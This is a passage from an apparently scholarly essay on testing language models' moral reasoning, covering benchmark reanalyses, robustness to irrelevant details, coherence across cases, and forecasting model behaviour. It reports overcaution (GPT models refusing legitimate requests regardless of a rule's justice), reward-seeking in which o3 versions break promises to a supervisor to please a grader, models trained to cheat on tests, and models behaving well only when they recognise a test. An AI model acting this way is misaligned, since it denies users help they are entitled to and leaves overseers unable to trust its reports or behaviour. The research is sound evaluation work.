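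In early tests, the best overall scores were about 70 per cent or a little higher. Models met 77.5 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harm but only 41.5 per cent of those about logical reasoning. MINT Lab took this to mean that models had learned to give inoffensive answers without the reasoning that would support them.

Zhu and Lazar thought that these scores underestimated the models. A good answer to a dilemma doesn't mention everything that might matter, and the philosophers had written rubrics rather than open-ended answers. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write rubrics too, and checked how much of each human rubric appeared in the model's. They tested three frontier models and four small ones on 100 dilemmas, with the following results.

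| Model | Score for open-ended analysis (%) | Human rubric captured by model's rubric (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1 | 85.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2 |

Surprisingly, the table shows that Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a good laptop, captured more of the human rubrics than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have most of the relevant moral knowledge and differ from large ones mainly in how they use it. That may be right, since a great deal of training text discusses harm, honesty and consent.

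But the result could also mean that the task is too easy. The measure rewards a model for every human criterion its rubric covers and does not penalize irrelevant ones, so longer rubrics have an advantage. In a sample of 100 dilemmas, human rubrics had about 23 criteria each, while Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about 28 and GPT-5.4 about 36. A list that mentions everyone affected, the likely consequences, the duties involved and the limits of what we know would cover part of almost any rubric. Comparing a model's rubric for one dilemma with the philosophers' rubric for another would help show how much this matters. If the model's rubric still covered 60 per cent of the criteria, most of the 81 per cent that Llama 3.2 3B achieved would not require understanding the particular case.

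The open-ended scores do differ between large and small models, by about 10 to 18 points. They also measure something closer to the answers users receive. Someone who asks whether to report a colleague wants the few considerations that decide the matter, and a model that could list many considerations might still choose the wrong ones.

Models also raised points that the philosophers had left out. Zhu and Lazar selected the 100 dilemmas whose human rubrics seemed to contain the most unusual points, and compared those rubrics with rubrics from 11 models. They counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's rubric and 2,542 that appeared only in a philosopher's. Much of the difference came from practical wisdom and framing, such as suggesting concrete steps or connecting the reasons to the conclusion. On consequences, harms and benefits, the philosophers had slightly more unique points,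 917 against 878. Whether the models noticed more of what mattered morally therefore depends partly on whether advice about how to reason counts as a moral consideration, which Zhu and Lazar acknowledge is disputable.

Under MoReBench's instructions, each criterion in the human rubrics should describe what most good answers would include, without tying them to one line of argument. Zhu and Lazar then had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 criteria for the 500 public dilemmas and rewrite those that broke this rule, after which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. The two models changed 44 per cent of the criteria. For a dilemma about a therapist's advice, one criterion had required an answer to describe the bad precedent set by habitually ignoring the therapist. The new version required the answer to address the importance of the recommendation and the patient's reasons for hesitating.

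With the rewritten rubrics, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 per cent. Some of that increase is fair, because an excellent answer could easily choose a different argument and leave out the point about precedent. But broad criteria are also easier to meet, so the new rubrics may give full marks to answers that barely engage with the case. Gemma 3 4B, another small model, now scored 89.0, just below Claude Opus 4.6 at 90.2 and well above Claude Sonnet 4 at 84.2. Language models also made the judgment that 44 per cent of the criteria were too narrow, and it would help to know whether human philosophers agree. Two other models rated the human rubrics as less general than the models' rubrics, but they might share a bias towards the way models write.

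Nobody knows how a philosopher would score on the original, open-ended task, so, as Zhu and Lazar point out, a score of 60 or 70 per cent could be worse than human performance, equal to it or better. Their reanalysis shows that the original scores are poor evidence that models reason badly. It gives less support to Lazar's view that reasoning well about individual written cases is "either solved or solvable", because the tests on which models now do best hardly distinguish a frontier model from one a small fraction of its size.

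### Changes that should not matter

Other studies test whether models' verdicts change when something morally irrelevant is altered. Some of the largest effects come from the oldest models. Takemoto asked models whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail, and reported preferences much like people's, such as saving humans over pets. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, later repeated this experiment with Llama 2 7B. When they changed the labels of the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the model's apparent preferences almost completely reversed.

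They found that the model's choices depended on how the options were labelled. With the new labels, it nearly always chose (B) when it gave a valid answer, whereas with the old ones it leaned towards Case 1. In Takemoto's program, choosing Case 1 counted as saving the larger group three times as often as it counted as saving the smaller one. A model that tended to choose the first option regardless of its content would therefore have appeared to favour saving more lives.

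Oh and Demberg corrected the imbalance and tried 16 versions of the prompt on four models with downloadable weights. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest, gave the same answer to all 16 in 12.6 per cent of cases, and the other three did so in fewer than 2 per cent. Oh and Demberg also ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the corrected cases, but did not vary the prompt for them.

Not every reversal in these figures is a moral mistake. If two groups of pedestrians differ only in that one is male and the other female, most people would say that neither has a stronger claim to be saved, so the label is as good a way as any to break the tie. Llama 3.1 70B reversed its choice in 70 per cent of such comparisons on average. It reversed in 22 per cent of choices between more and fewer lives, and in 16 per cent of choices between people and pets, where a label should not lead anyone to save the pets. The model was therefore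 more consistent when there was a good reason to prefer one group.

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took more natural cases from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong. They asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B to assign blame in 2,939 posts, then edited the posts and asked again. Small edits, such as changing the weather or deleting a sentence, changed 7.5 per cent of verdicts. The models also gave different verdicts in 4 to 13 per cent of cases when nothing in the post had changed, so the small edits had little effect beyond this random variation. Retelling the story from a different point of view or without the forum's usual language changed 24.3 per cent of verdicts.

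Point of view is less obviously irrelevant to a moral verdict. A person who writes "I told my sister she couldn't bring her baby" may sound sorry or smug, and a neutral third-person version can lose that tone. The researchers' two reviewers agreed that the edits they checked preserved the central conflict, but blame can depend on more than that. Another edit added that the narrator had reacted this way before, which may be a good reason for a model to blame the narrator more. It is harder to defend a model that changes its verdict because the narrator adds that most people think they overreacted.

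Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also left the story alone and changed the instructions, for example by asking for the explanation before the verdict. Verdicts under different structured instructions agreed only 67.6 per cent of the time. When they included a version with no instructions, the verdicts matched in 35.7 per cent of cases. These numbers exaggerate how often an ordinary user would see a reversal. The researchers had chosen equal numbers of cases from four kinds of verdict, including those where nobody was to blame, which were the least stable. For the version without instructions, another model had to turn free-form advice into a verdict, a task on which even two human readers agreed only 66 per cent of the time. Still, it is worrying that a developer can change who gets the blame by putting the explanation first, since this adds no facts about the quarrel.

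Some psychology experiments suggest that people are more helpful when they can smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested whether irrelevant details also affect language models' moral judgments. They placed a short story, such as one about a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, before each moral question and measured the probability that the model assigned to each answer. They tested Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and GPT-4.1.

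In easy cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, an unpleasant story made Llama 3.2 3B less likely to choose the moral action, by an average of 30 percentage points. When Gemma 3 4B judged other people's everyday behaviour, such a story raised the probability of the verdict "wrong" by 48 points. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and made some of them worse.

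The emotion in the stories explains only part of these effects. In the easy cases, unpleasant stories lowered the probability of the moral action by at most 9 points compared with neutral stories, such as one about getting ready for work, so most of Llama's 30-point drop seems to come from including any story at all. The unpleasant content mattered more in Gemma's judgments of other people, where the gap between unpleasant and neutral stories was 53 points. A lower probability also does not always change the most likely answer. If the probability of helping the victim falls from 95 to 65 per cent, helping is still the more likely answer, though the model will leave him in the road more often if its answers are sampled at random.

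Effects on GPT-4.1 were consistently smaller, and Shaw and colleagues say it is unclear how far the results apply to larger models. The 1,000-case study used their stories with eight newer models, but it recorded only the features the models listed and did not ask them what to do, so it is unknown whether a foul smell would shift the verdicts of a model like Claude Opus 4.6. The difference between listing features and deciding what to do is important. Llama 3.2 3B wrote rubrics that captured 81 per cent of the philosophers' considerations, but irrelevant details evidently still affected its choices in Shaw's experiment, where it lost 30 points.

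### Changes that should matter

A model that never changed its answer would pass every test of robustness, so testers also need to change something relevant and check whether the answer changes accordingly. Lazar describes a study, *Blind Refusal*, in which he, Cameron Pattison and Lorenzo Manuali gave models requests for help getting round a rule. In some cases the rule was unjust, absurd or imposed by someone without the authority to do so, and helping would harm nobody. In the control cases, a refusal would have been justified.

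OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in all conditions. Grok made the opposite mistake, helping with the harmless requests but also with many that were obviously harmful. Claude and Gemini distinguished better between the two kinds of request, though they too refused some people they should have helped. The GPT models' results outside the control cases suggest that they refused because a rule existed, largely regardless of whether it deserved to be followed. The control cases alone would have made them seem principled. Lazar blames post-training rather than an inability to tell the difference.

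### Coherence across cases

In *Incoherent Values?*, Lazar, Elena Ajayi and Angelica Chowdhury tested a simple form of coherence. They took 100 statements about possible outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, gradually increasing one desirable feature. They call each series a ladder. As an illustration, a ladder might begin with one village getting clean water and end with a thousand villages getting it. When asked directly, each model confirmed the intended order about 97 per cent of the time.

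They then asked the model to choose between each version and some unrelated outcome, such as the restoration of a famous painting. For every version, they repeated the choice 20 times, with the options in reverse order for half of them, and recorded how often it won. If *w*₁ is the win rate of the first version and *w*₇ that of the seventh, a coherent model should satisfy

*w*₁ ≤ *w*₂ ≤ … ≤ *w*₇.

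A model fails the test if it chooses clean water for ten villages over the painting 14 times out of 20, but chooses clean water for a hundred villages over the painting only nine times. A model can prefer the painting to all seven alternatives and still pass, however odd that seems. The test doesn't require deciding how much a painting is worth, which makes it attractive when people disagree about values. It is similar to the monotonicity condition that Libert and colleagues propose.

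The best models scored between 70 and 80 per cent, while GLM 4.5 Base, which has only been pretrained, scored 10 per cent. Lazar at one point describes the score as the share of cases that violated the rule, but his comparison makes sense only if it is the share that obeyed it. If so, the later stages of training appear to make a model's choices far more coherent, although GLM 4.5 Base is a single example. Some of the remaining failures could be due to chance. A model that has a 50 per cent chance of choosing an outcome will often choose it eight or twelve times in 20, so two neighbouring versions can easily end up in the wrong order.

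Models failed more often on some subjects than on others, which chance would not explain. According to Lazar, models were more coherent about statements that resembled their alignment training, the part of training that shapes their values and conduct. He suspects that this training gives a model a stable character only on familiar subjects, and that elsewhere the model draws on the jumble of outlooks in its training text. His group has not yet tested this. If he is right, good results on familiar moral topics would be weak evidence of how models handle unfamiliar ones. It would also help explain why models looked capable on standard dilemmas but erratic in stranger comparisons.

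Older studies found a different kind of incoherence, between the values models state and the judgments they make. MINT Lab describes work by Nunes and colleagues, who asked GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 how much they valued things like loyalty or fairness, and then asked them to judge particular actions. The models answered each questionnaire reasonably consistently, but their stated values accounted for only 1 to 10 per cent of the variation in their judgments of actions, compared with 17 to 38 per cent in people. People's stated values also left most of the variation unexplained, so perfect coherence would be a strange standard for competence. Even so, someone who asked those models what they valued would have learned very little about how they would judge a case.

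In another study that MINT Lab reports, Yuan and colleagues gave 20 models 1,730 dilemmas in which both options were defensible. The models chose truth over loyalty 93 per cent of the time, and their preferences mostly stayed the same even when the researchers spelled out bad consequences. But when the researchers reworded the dilemmas, the most advanced models of the time gave consistent answers to only 60 to 80 per cent of them. A model can therefore have a strong preference on average and still be inconsistent on many of the individual cases that users ask about.

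### From answers to what produces them

Researchers can ask a model to justify its answer, but none of the papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed checked whether a model's justifications had anything to do with how it reached its verdict. MINT Lab reports that Samway and colleagues gave more than 50 models variations on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards fewer. The models appealed more to duties and rights when they reasoned before answering, and more to consequences when they explained an answer afterwards. At least one of these accounts must have left out something important, unless the order of the task changed the reasons themselves.

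The reasoning a model writes before it answers can still be revealing. Shaw and colleagues found that, after reading a story about a messy roommate, Qwen3 4B speculated that the user might be in a bad mood and considered what a person in that mood would be likely to do, although the question was what the user *should* do. On this evidence, the model was behaving like the predictor of popular opinion discussed earlier, for which a bad mood is useful evidence. Shaw and colleagues suggest that stories about bad experiences in the training text may often excuse bad behaviour, so a model that continues the text plausibly will behave worse after reading one.

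Controlled changes to a case provide firmer evidence than either kind of explanation. If replacing the parked Volvo with a cyclist reliably makes the advice more urgent, the change influenced the advice, but the model may have responded to the word "cyclist" and not to the injury. A tester can describe the injury in plain words or in another language, and each description that has the same effect makes it less likely that the model is responding only to particular wording. This evidence can become very strong for the cases tested, but two models that agree on all of them could still give different answers to the next one because they reached their earlier answers differently.

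Evidence from inside a model could help tell them apart. Suppose researchers found a pattern of internal activity that appeared whenever a case involved an injury, whatever words described it. They could then weaken the pattern without changing the text, as in the study of the model that learned Othello. If the advice became less urgent and little else changed, it would be hard to argue that the model was merely reacting to a word.

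None of the studies of moral reasoning described here did this. The closest work concerns emotion. Shaw and colleagues report that Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found internal representations that tend to become active in situations associated with particular emotions, and that the ones related to desperation may drive models towards unethical actions. This suggests a possible explanation for the effect of unpleasant stories. To test it, researchers could keep the description of the foul smell in the prompt, suppress the relevant representation, and check whether the model returns to the verdict it gave without the story.

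Even then, researchers have to decide what an internal pattern represents, usually by checking which texts activate it. A pattern that responds only to violent vocabulary would look like a representation of harm if all the test cases used violent vocabulary. To detect this mistake, researchers would need a case like those in the second experiment of 2025, where somebody gets hurt but the text contains no loaded words.

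## Does predicting a model's behaviour require evidence of competence?

Haas and colleagues hold that proof of competence is probably the best evidence that a model will keep behaving well. Their reasoning can be set out in four steps:

1. A model in use meets situations that no test covered.
2. Its good answers in tests may rest on cues that merely accompany the morally relevant considerations.
3. In new situations, those cues can fail.
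4. So evidence of what the answers rest on predicts the model's behaviour better than the answers alone do.

Simpler systems have already failed in this way. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a program that learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The program had learned to run right, which looked like collecting coins until researchers moved the coin and the program ran past it. Another program had learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray, which made it seem able to detect pneumonia.

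### Two explanations of one record

Suppose a housing association uses a language model to sort tenants' emails about repairs into an urgent queue and an ordinary queue. Staff test it on last winter's emails and agree with 99 per cent of its decisions.

They can think of two explanations for this record that seem equally likely. On the *danger hypothesis*, the model responds to what might happen to the people in the flat. On the *tone hypothesis*, it responds to how upset the email sounds. Last winter, tenants without heating usually sounded upset and tenants with a squeaky door usually didn't, so both hypotheses predict 99 per cent.

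This winter many tenants will ask a chatbot to write their emails, which will make them all sound equally calm. The danger hypothesis still predicts that the model will be right 99 per cent of the time, but the tone hypothesis now predicts 60 per cent. The expected accuracy is

0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.795,

or 79.5 per cent. The association will almost certainly not see 79.5 per cent, since the true figure will be close to either 99 or 60. Trying the model on another thousand of last winter's emails wouldn't help staff find out which, because both hypotheses predict the same results.

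Instead, they write ten emails in which the tone doesn't match the danger. In one, a tenant chats about the new bins and cheerfully mentions that the kitchen has smelled of gas since Tuesday. In another, a tenant is furious about the colour of the stairwell. These cases are harder than ordinary ones, so under the danger hypothesis the model's chance of passing each is only 95 per cent. Under the tone hypothesis it is 30 per cent. The model passes nine of the ten.

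To see how strongly this favours the danger hypothesis, we divide the probability of the result on one hypothesis by its probability on the other:

(0.95⁹ × 0.05) / (0.30⁹ × 0.70) ≈ 0.0315 / 0.0000138 ≈ 2,300.

The failure could have come at any of ten places, but that multiplies both probabilities by ten and cancels out. Because the hypotheses started out equally likely, the odds are now about 2,300 to 1 in favour of danger, which is a probability of about 99.96 per cent. The revised forecast is

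0.9996 × 0.99 + 0.0004 × 0.60 ≈ 0.9898,

so staff should now expect the model to be right almost 99 per cent of the time.

If the model had passed only three of the ten, the forecast would have dropped to about 60 per cent. That forecast would have been just as useful, because staff would have known to read the calm emails themselves. Evidence that a model lacks competence can therefore improve a prediction as much as evidence that it is competent. The argument supports finding out what a model responds to, whether or not the answer is reassuring.

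How much the forecast improves depends on the starting assumptions. If staff had given the tone hypothesis only a 1 per cent chance, their first forecast would have been 98.6 per cent, and the ten emails could have raised it by less than half a percentage point. Other researchers got reversals by relabelling options or retelling a story, which is a reason not to start out so confident that the tone hypothesis is false.

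A more serious problem is that staff considered only two hypotheses. A third, the *vocabulary hypothesis*, is that the model responds to words such as "gas", "sparks" and "mould". If every dangerous email that staff wrote contained such a word, this hypothesis also predicts a 95 per cent pass rate. But some tenants will use none of these words and write only that the baby's room is eleven degrees, so suppose it predicts 70 per cent accuracy this winter. If staff had initially given it a 10 per cent chance and the other two 45 per cent each, then after nine passes it would have an 18 per cent chance, and the forecast would be about 93.7 per cent. A thousand more emails of the same kind could not raise the forecast much further, because the danger and vocabulary hypotheses predict the same results on them. To distinguish the two, staff would have to think of the vocabulary hypothesis and test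 the model on an email like the one about the cold bedroom.

### When a track record is enough

Suppose nobody starts using a chatbot, and next winter's emails are just like last winter's. Staff can then pick emails at random and check the model's decisions without a hypothesis about how it makes them. If the model's true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* emails is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5 per cent when *p* is 3/*n*. So if staff find no errors in 3,000 emails, they have good evidence that the error rate is below one in a thousand, even if the model responds only to tone.

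Large samples of a model's behaviour can support a prediction without any claim about competence, if the setting is narrow and stable. They are less useful for predicting mistakes that are rare and terrible. To show by this method that a model causes a death less than once in a million decisions, testers would need to observe about three million decisions without a death.

A record can also become informative again after a change. If the model sorts the first twenty chatbot-written emails correctly, the result favours the danger hypothesis over the tone hypothesis by (0.99/0.60)²⁰, or more than 22,000 to 1, which is stronger evidence than the ten invented emails provided. But if the tone hypothesis is true, the model will get about eight of those twenty wrong, and a family may spend a weekend without heating before anyone notices. Testing with the invented emails would reveal the problem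 before any tenant depends on the model.

Lazar thinks that most of the interesting uses of AI will not be narrow or stable. *Agents*, models that carry out tasks as well as answering questions, already work across many kinds of software, and the number of situations they could face grows very quickly as their abilities expand. He argues that developers cannot write a complete list of rules for agents, just as nobody can for people, and that human reviewers cannot check every decision without losing the benefits of using agents. He accepts that developers could restrict what agents can do or where they work. That would make their behaviour easier to predict from a record, but it would remove much of what makes agents valuable.

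Some cues never fail in practice, even across a wide range of situations. The grocer in Arpaly's imaginary world always acts well because what is profitable there is always fair, and a customer who knows this can predict his prices perfectly. The argument from prediction therefore works only if there is some reason to expect that a cue and the consideration it accompanies will not always occur together. In the email example, the reason was that tenants had started using chatbots. Without such a reason, the possibility that an answer rests on a cue may matter for whether the model deserves credit, but it matters little for predicting what the model will do.

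### Whether competence adds anything to behaviour

A sceptic might object that the staff observed only ten more outputs, not competence, and that the calculation used nothing else. On this view, a varied record predicts better than a narrow one, and the prediction does not need the concept of competence.

The sceptic is right about the evidence, but the staff needed a hypothesis about what the model's answers depend on to decide which emails to write. Emails can vary in length, spelling, the tenant's surname and the day of the week, and varying only those would have left danger and tone as hard to distinguish as before. Staff can also use the hypothesis to predict the model's response to cases that resemble none of the ten, such as a voicemail from a tenant who has just smelled gas. They can't tell from the record alone whether a voicemail is similar enough to an email for the past results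 to apply.

This answers the charge of circularity but limits what anyone can claim. Staff infer competence from some outputs and use it to predict others, so the prediction can be no more secure than the inference. When a model passes every contrast case anyone has thought of, competence is the best explanation only if nobody can think of another plausible one that predicts failure.

### Judging an act and helping with it

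When the model puts an email in the urgent queue, its judgment and its action are the same. But an agent may judge an act to be wrong and still do it, so it can have analytical competence without practical competence. Its good judgments predict good conduct only if it acts on them.

*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* describes two experiments on acts that harm nobody but that most people condemn, like the one in the title. In the first, GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 judged these acts much as people do, though slightly more leniently. Ratings of how bothersome an act was predicted how wrong the models judged it to be, but ratings of harm did not. In the second, GPT-5 worked as an agent. It consistently condemned the acts but frequently helped with them when a user directly asked. It always refused in a control case where the user had an openly malicious purpose.

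The researchers conclude that language models do not reliably act on their moral evaluations, especially when no harm is involved. But helping someone do what you disapprove of isn't always a moral failure. A vegetarian waiter can think it wrong to eat meat and still bring a customer a steak, because the customer is entitled to choose her own meal. GPT-5 may have been treating harmless acts as the user's own business, which would also explain why malice made such a difference. The second experiment tested only GPT-5, so the gap between verdicts and actions may differ in other models. For GPT-5, whether the user meant harm would have predicted refusals much better than the model's own verdicts, which would often have given the wrong prediction.

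*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* looks for a gap within written answers. Kasat, Singh and colleagues asked 13 models about six well-known dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his wife. A language model then classified more than 600 answers using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. The lowest stages deal with punishment and self-interest, the middle ones with rules and expectations, and the highest two with abstract principles. About 86 per cent of the models' answers fell in the highest two stages, compared with about 20 per cent of typical human answers.

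Overall, the models' justifications fitted their choices fairly well, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect one). But some models, especially GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, tended to give justifications based on high principles and then choose an option that the researchers associated with a lower stage. The gap was smallest in DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking, which had extra training in reasoning.

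A choice may not have a moral stage. Kohlberg classified people by their reasons, and a man might decline to steal a drug because he fears prison or because he believes that everyone's rights depend on respect for the law. Some of the apparent gap could therefore come from assigning stages to choices. The uniform justifications are a more straightforward problem for prediction. If a model appeals to human dignity in nearly every answer, that appeal is little help in predicting which option it will choose.

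### Predicting conduct from choices

A forecaster could ignore a model's statements about morality and look at its choices. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with AIRiskDilemmas, a set of 3,000 dilemmas in which an AI system must choose between two actions. In one, an AI monitor discovers that another AI has exaggerated how well an experimental medicine works, but without the medicine some terminally ill children will die. If a model chooses to report the exaggeration, that counts as a win for truthfulness over protection. The paper combines thousands of these results into a ranking of 16 values for each model, using the Elo system that ranks chess players.

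These rankings bore little resemblance to the models' stated priorities. When asked directly, both GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked privacy 14th out of 16 values, but it came first in their choices. The rank correlation between stated and chosen priorities was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. With only 16 values, neither correlation is clearly different from zero, so it is safer to conclude that the models' answers were useless for predicting their choices than that they were misleading.

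The rankings gave some idea of how a model would act in particular cases. In one dilemma, an AI teacher has instructions to grade only the technique of a student's essay, but the essay contains a coded plea for help about trouble at home. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3, which ranked care among their top three values, chose to tell a human, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ranked it 10th and 11th, did not.

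Chiu and colleagues also examined whether the rankings could predict risky conduct. Within the dilemmas, an action that supported truthfulness was 78 per cent less likely to involve seeking power. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet had labelled both the values and the risks, and some of the connections are nearly true by definition. For example, a labeller that describes an action as truthful is unlikely to label it as deception too.

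A comparison with HarmBench is more informative. HarmBench tests whether models comply with harmful requests, such as requests for help with cybercrime or biological weapons, and the dilemmas included no such requests. Across 28 models, those that ranked privacy, truthfulness and respect higher tended to behave more safely, with correlations of 0.51, 0.43 and 0.40. Those that ranked sustainability, learning and care higher tended to behave less safely, with correlations of −0.55, −0.49 and −0.48. These correlations are moderate, so there must be many exceptions, and models from the same company are not really independent examples.

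Still, a model's choices in one kind of case helped somewhat to predict its conduct in another, without anyone having to establish that it chose for the right reasons. Giving priority to care was associated with more harmful behaviour on HarmBench, even though most people would welcome that priority in an assistant, so it would be a mistake to read the rankings as a list of virtues.

### Models that side with their grader

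The study by Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the AI safety group Apollo Research, is the closest to the email example. It concerns *reinforcement learning*, in which a grader, usually automated, scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model might learn from this to do what its developers want, or it might learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, which the researchers call *reward-seeking*. When the grader rewards what the developers want, both kinds of model behave the same way, so records of their ordinary behaviour cannot distinguish them.

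To separate them, the researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a world in which the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so neither copy had an example to imitate. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

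The documents had to describe a conflict between the grader's preferences and someone else's, because models tend to assume that everyone wants the same thing. In an earlier trial, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then gave it documents saying that EU law required a certain style of code. The model inferred that the leadership wanted that style too. If the documents had described only the grader's preferences, a model that followed those preferences might have been trying to please its users.

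The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. The late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The early version broke it 40 and 24 per cent of the time, respectively. Learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task rather than honesty roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by nearly 70 in the late one.

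One late copy kept its promise 91 per cent of the time, but comparison with the other copy shows that its honesty depended on what it believed the grader wanted. Someone who saw only the first copy would have thought it fairly honest. The comparison strongly supports the claim that good behaviour can rest on something that merely accompanies the right considerations. It also shows that competence isn't the only basis for prediction, since someone who knew what the late version believed about its grader could have predicted its conduct rather well without supposing that it cared about promises.

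In 14 other coding tests, o3's tendency to side with the grader generally increased during training, while its preferences between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed little. Training GPT-OSS-120B to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. Three models were also deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks the method correctly identified whom each had learned to please.

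The versions of o3 came from a run without safety training, so they were not the product OpenAI released. The researchers limit their claims to the coding tasks they tested, and say that a model might respond to a grader in one setting but not another. The findings therefore don't show how often deployed models keep promises for the wrong reason.

Reading a model's reasoning would reveal some reward-seeking but not all of it. On tests designed to elicit reward-seeking, the o3 versions mentioned the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. Evidence from inside models could help. Højmark and colleagues report that when Anthropic suppressed an internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. This is good evidence that the representation was influencing the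 model's behaviour.

If a model recognises a test, its answers are weaker evidence, since it may be behaving well only because it thinks someone is checking. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a grader's preference and the users' preference as a test and sided with the users. In the email example, a model that behaved well only when tested would pass the ten contrast cases as easily as a competent one. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises the same worry about the alignment tests that AI companies publish, because it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game them.

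### What could carry good conduct to new cases

Lazar responds to the worry that knowing what is right does not lead a model to do it. He thinks good conduct extends to unfamiliar situations through coherence between what a model represents and what it is disposed to do. If the two fit together only in familiar cases, nobody can know how they will be related in a new one. On his account, moral character requires enough understanding to know right from wrong, enough coherence to act on that understanding, and a moral outlook coherent enough for both to hold up in situations unlike anything in training.

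This is a plausible account of what a forecaster should hope to find, but a coherent model can extend bad conduct to new cases as readily as good conduct. The late version of o3 acted quite coherently on its beliefs about the grader. Lazar could answer that it lacked the coherence he has in mind, because it sometimes acknowledged the conflict in its reasoning and broke its promise anyway. That is a fair answer, but it means a test has to check the link between a model's moral understanding and its actions. His study of ladders of outcomes does not check that link, and he says it isn't meant to predict what models do in the real world. The models in the study were also less coherent on unfamiliar subjects, where coherence matters most to his account.

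Forecasts of the most dangerous kinds of behaviour can also draw on evidence about what a model is able to do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Some of its claims are about the models' dispositions, such as the claim that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. Others are about what the models could do unnoticed and whether safeguards would stop them. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

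The evaluation group METR reviewed this part of the argument in October. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the assessment as relatively lightweight. The assessment relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

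Where models lack the ability to cause a catastrophe, a forecast of low risk doesn't need evidence of moral competence. We can predict that a toddler won't rob a bank without knowing whether the toddler is honest. But evidence of limited capability can't predict whether a model will do something it is able to do, such as put a false statement on an insurance form, which any current model could. This evidence also becomes weaker as models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

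### When a forecast needs evidence of competence

The housing association would not need evidence of competence in a stable winter, because a random sample of emails would be enough. In a winter when tenants start using chatbots, the evidence would help but would not be essential, because staff could read every email themselves for the first month. That would be safer for the tenants but would cost more.

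These alternatives no longer suffice when a capable agent works in situations that nobody can list or sample in advance, and acts too quickly for anyone to stop a harmful decision. An old record may not apply to the new situations, and a new record would come too late. If the agent could also do serious damage, a forecast that it will behave well has to rest on evidence of what moves it to act. Evidence that it responds to a cue or a grader might still predict its conduct, but would give no general reason to expect that conduct to be good. In practice, a favourable forecast across such a wide range of situations requires evidence of competence, and specifically of practical competence, since an agent that analyses dilemmas well might still break its promises when it expects a reward for doing so.

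Even practical competence would not guarantee good results, because a competent agent can have the wrong facts. If a tenant falsely reports a smell of gas to get his door fixed sooner, a model that responds to danger will send the engineer to his flat first, while another family waits without heating.

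## Does public trust require evidence of competence, and what do people go by?

Staff at the housing association could write ten test emails and see how the model sorted them. A tenant with a damp bedroom has only one email to send, and she must decide whether to rely on the system or spend her lunch hour on the phone. Like her, most people who deal with language models know a little about what a model has done and almost nothing about why.

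Haas and colleagues think evidence of competence would help such people trust models appropriately. Whether the tenant needs that evidence depends partly on what trusting a model involves.

### Reliance, trust and confidence

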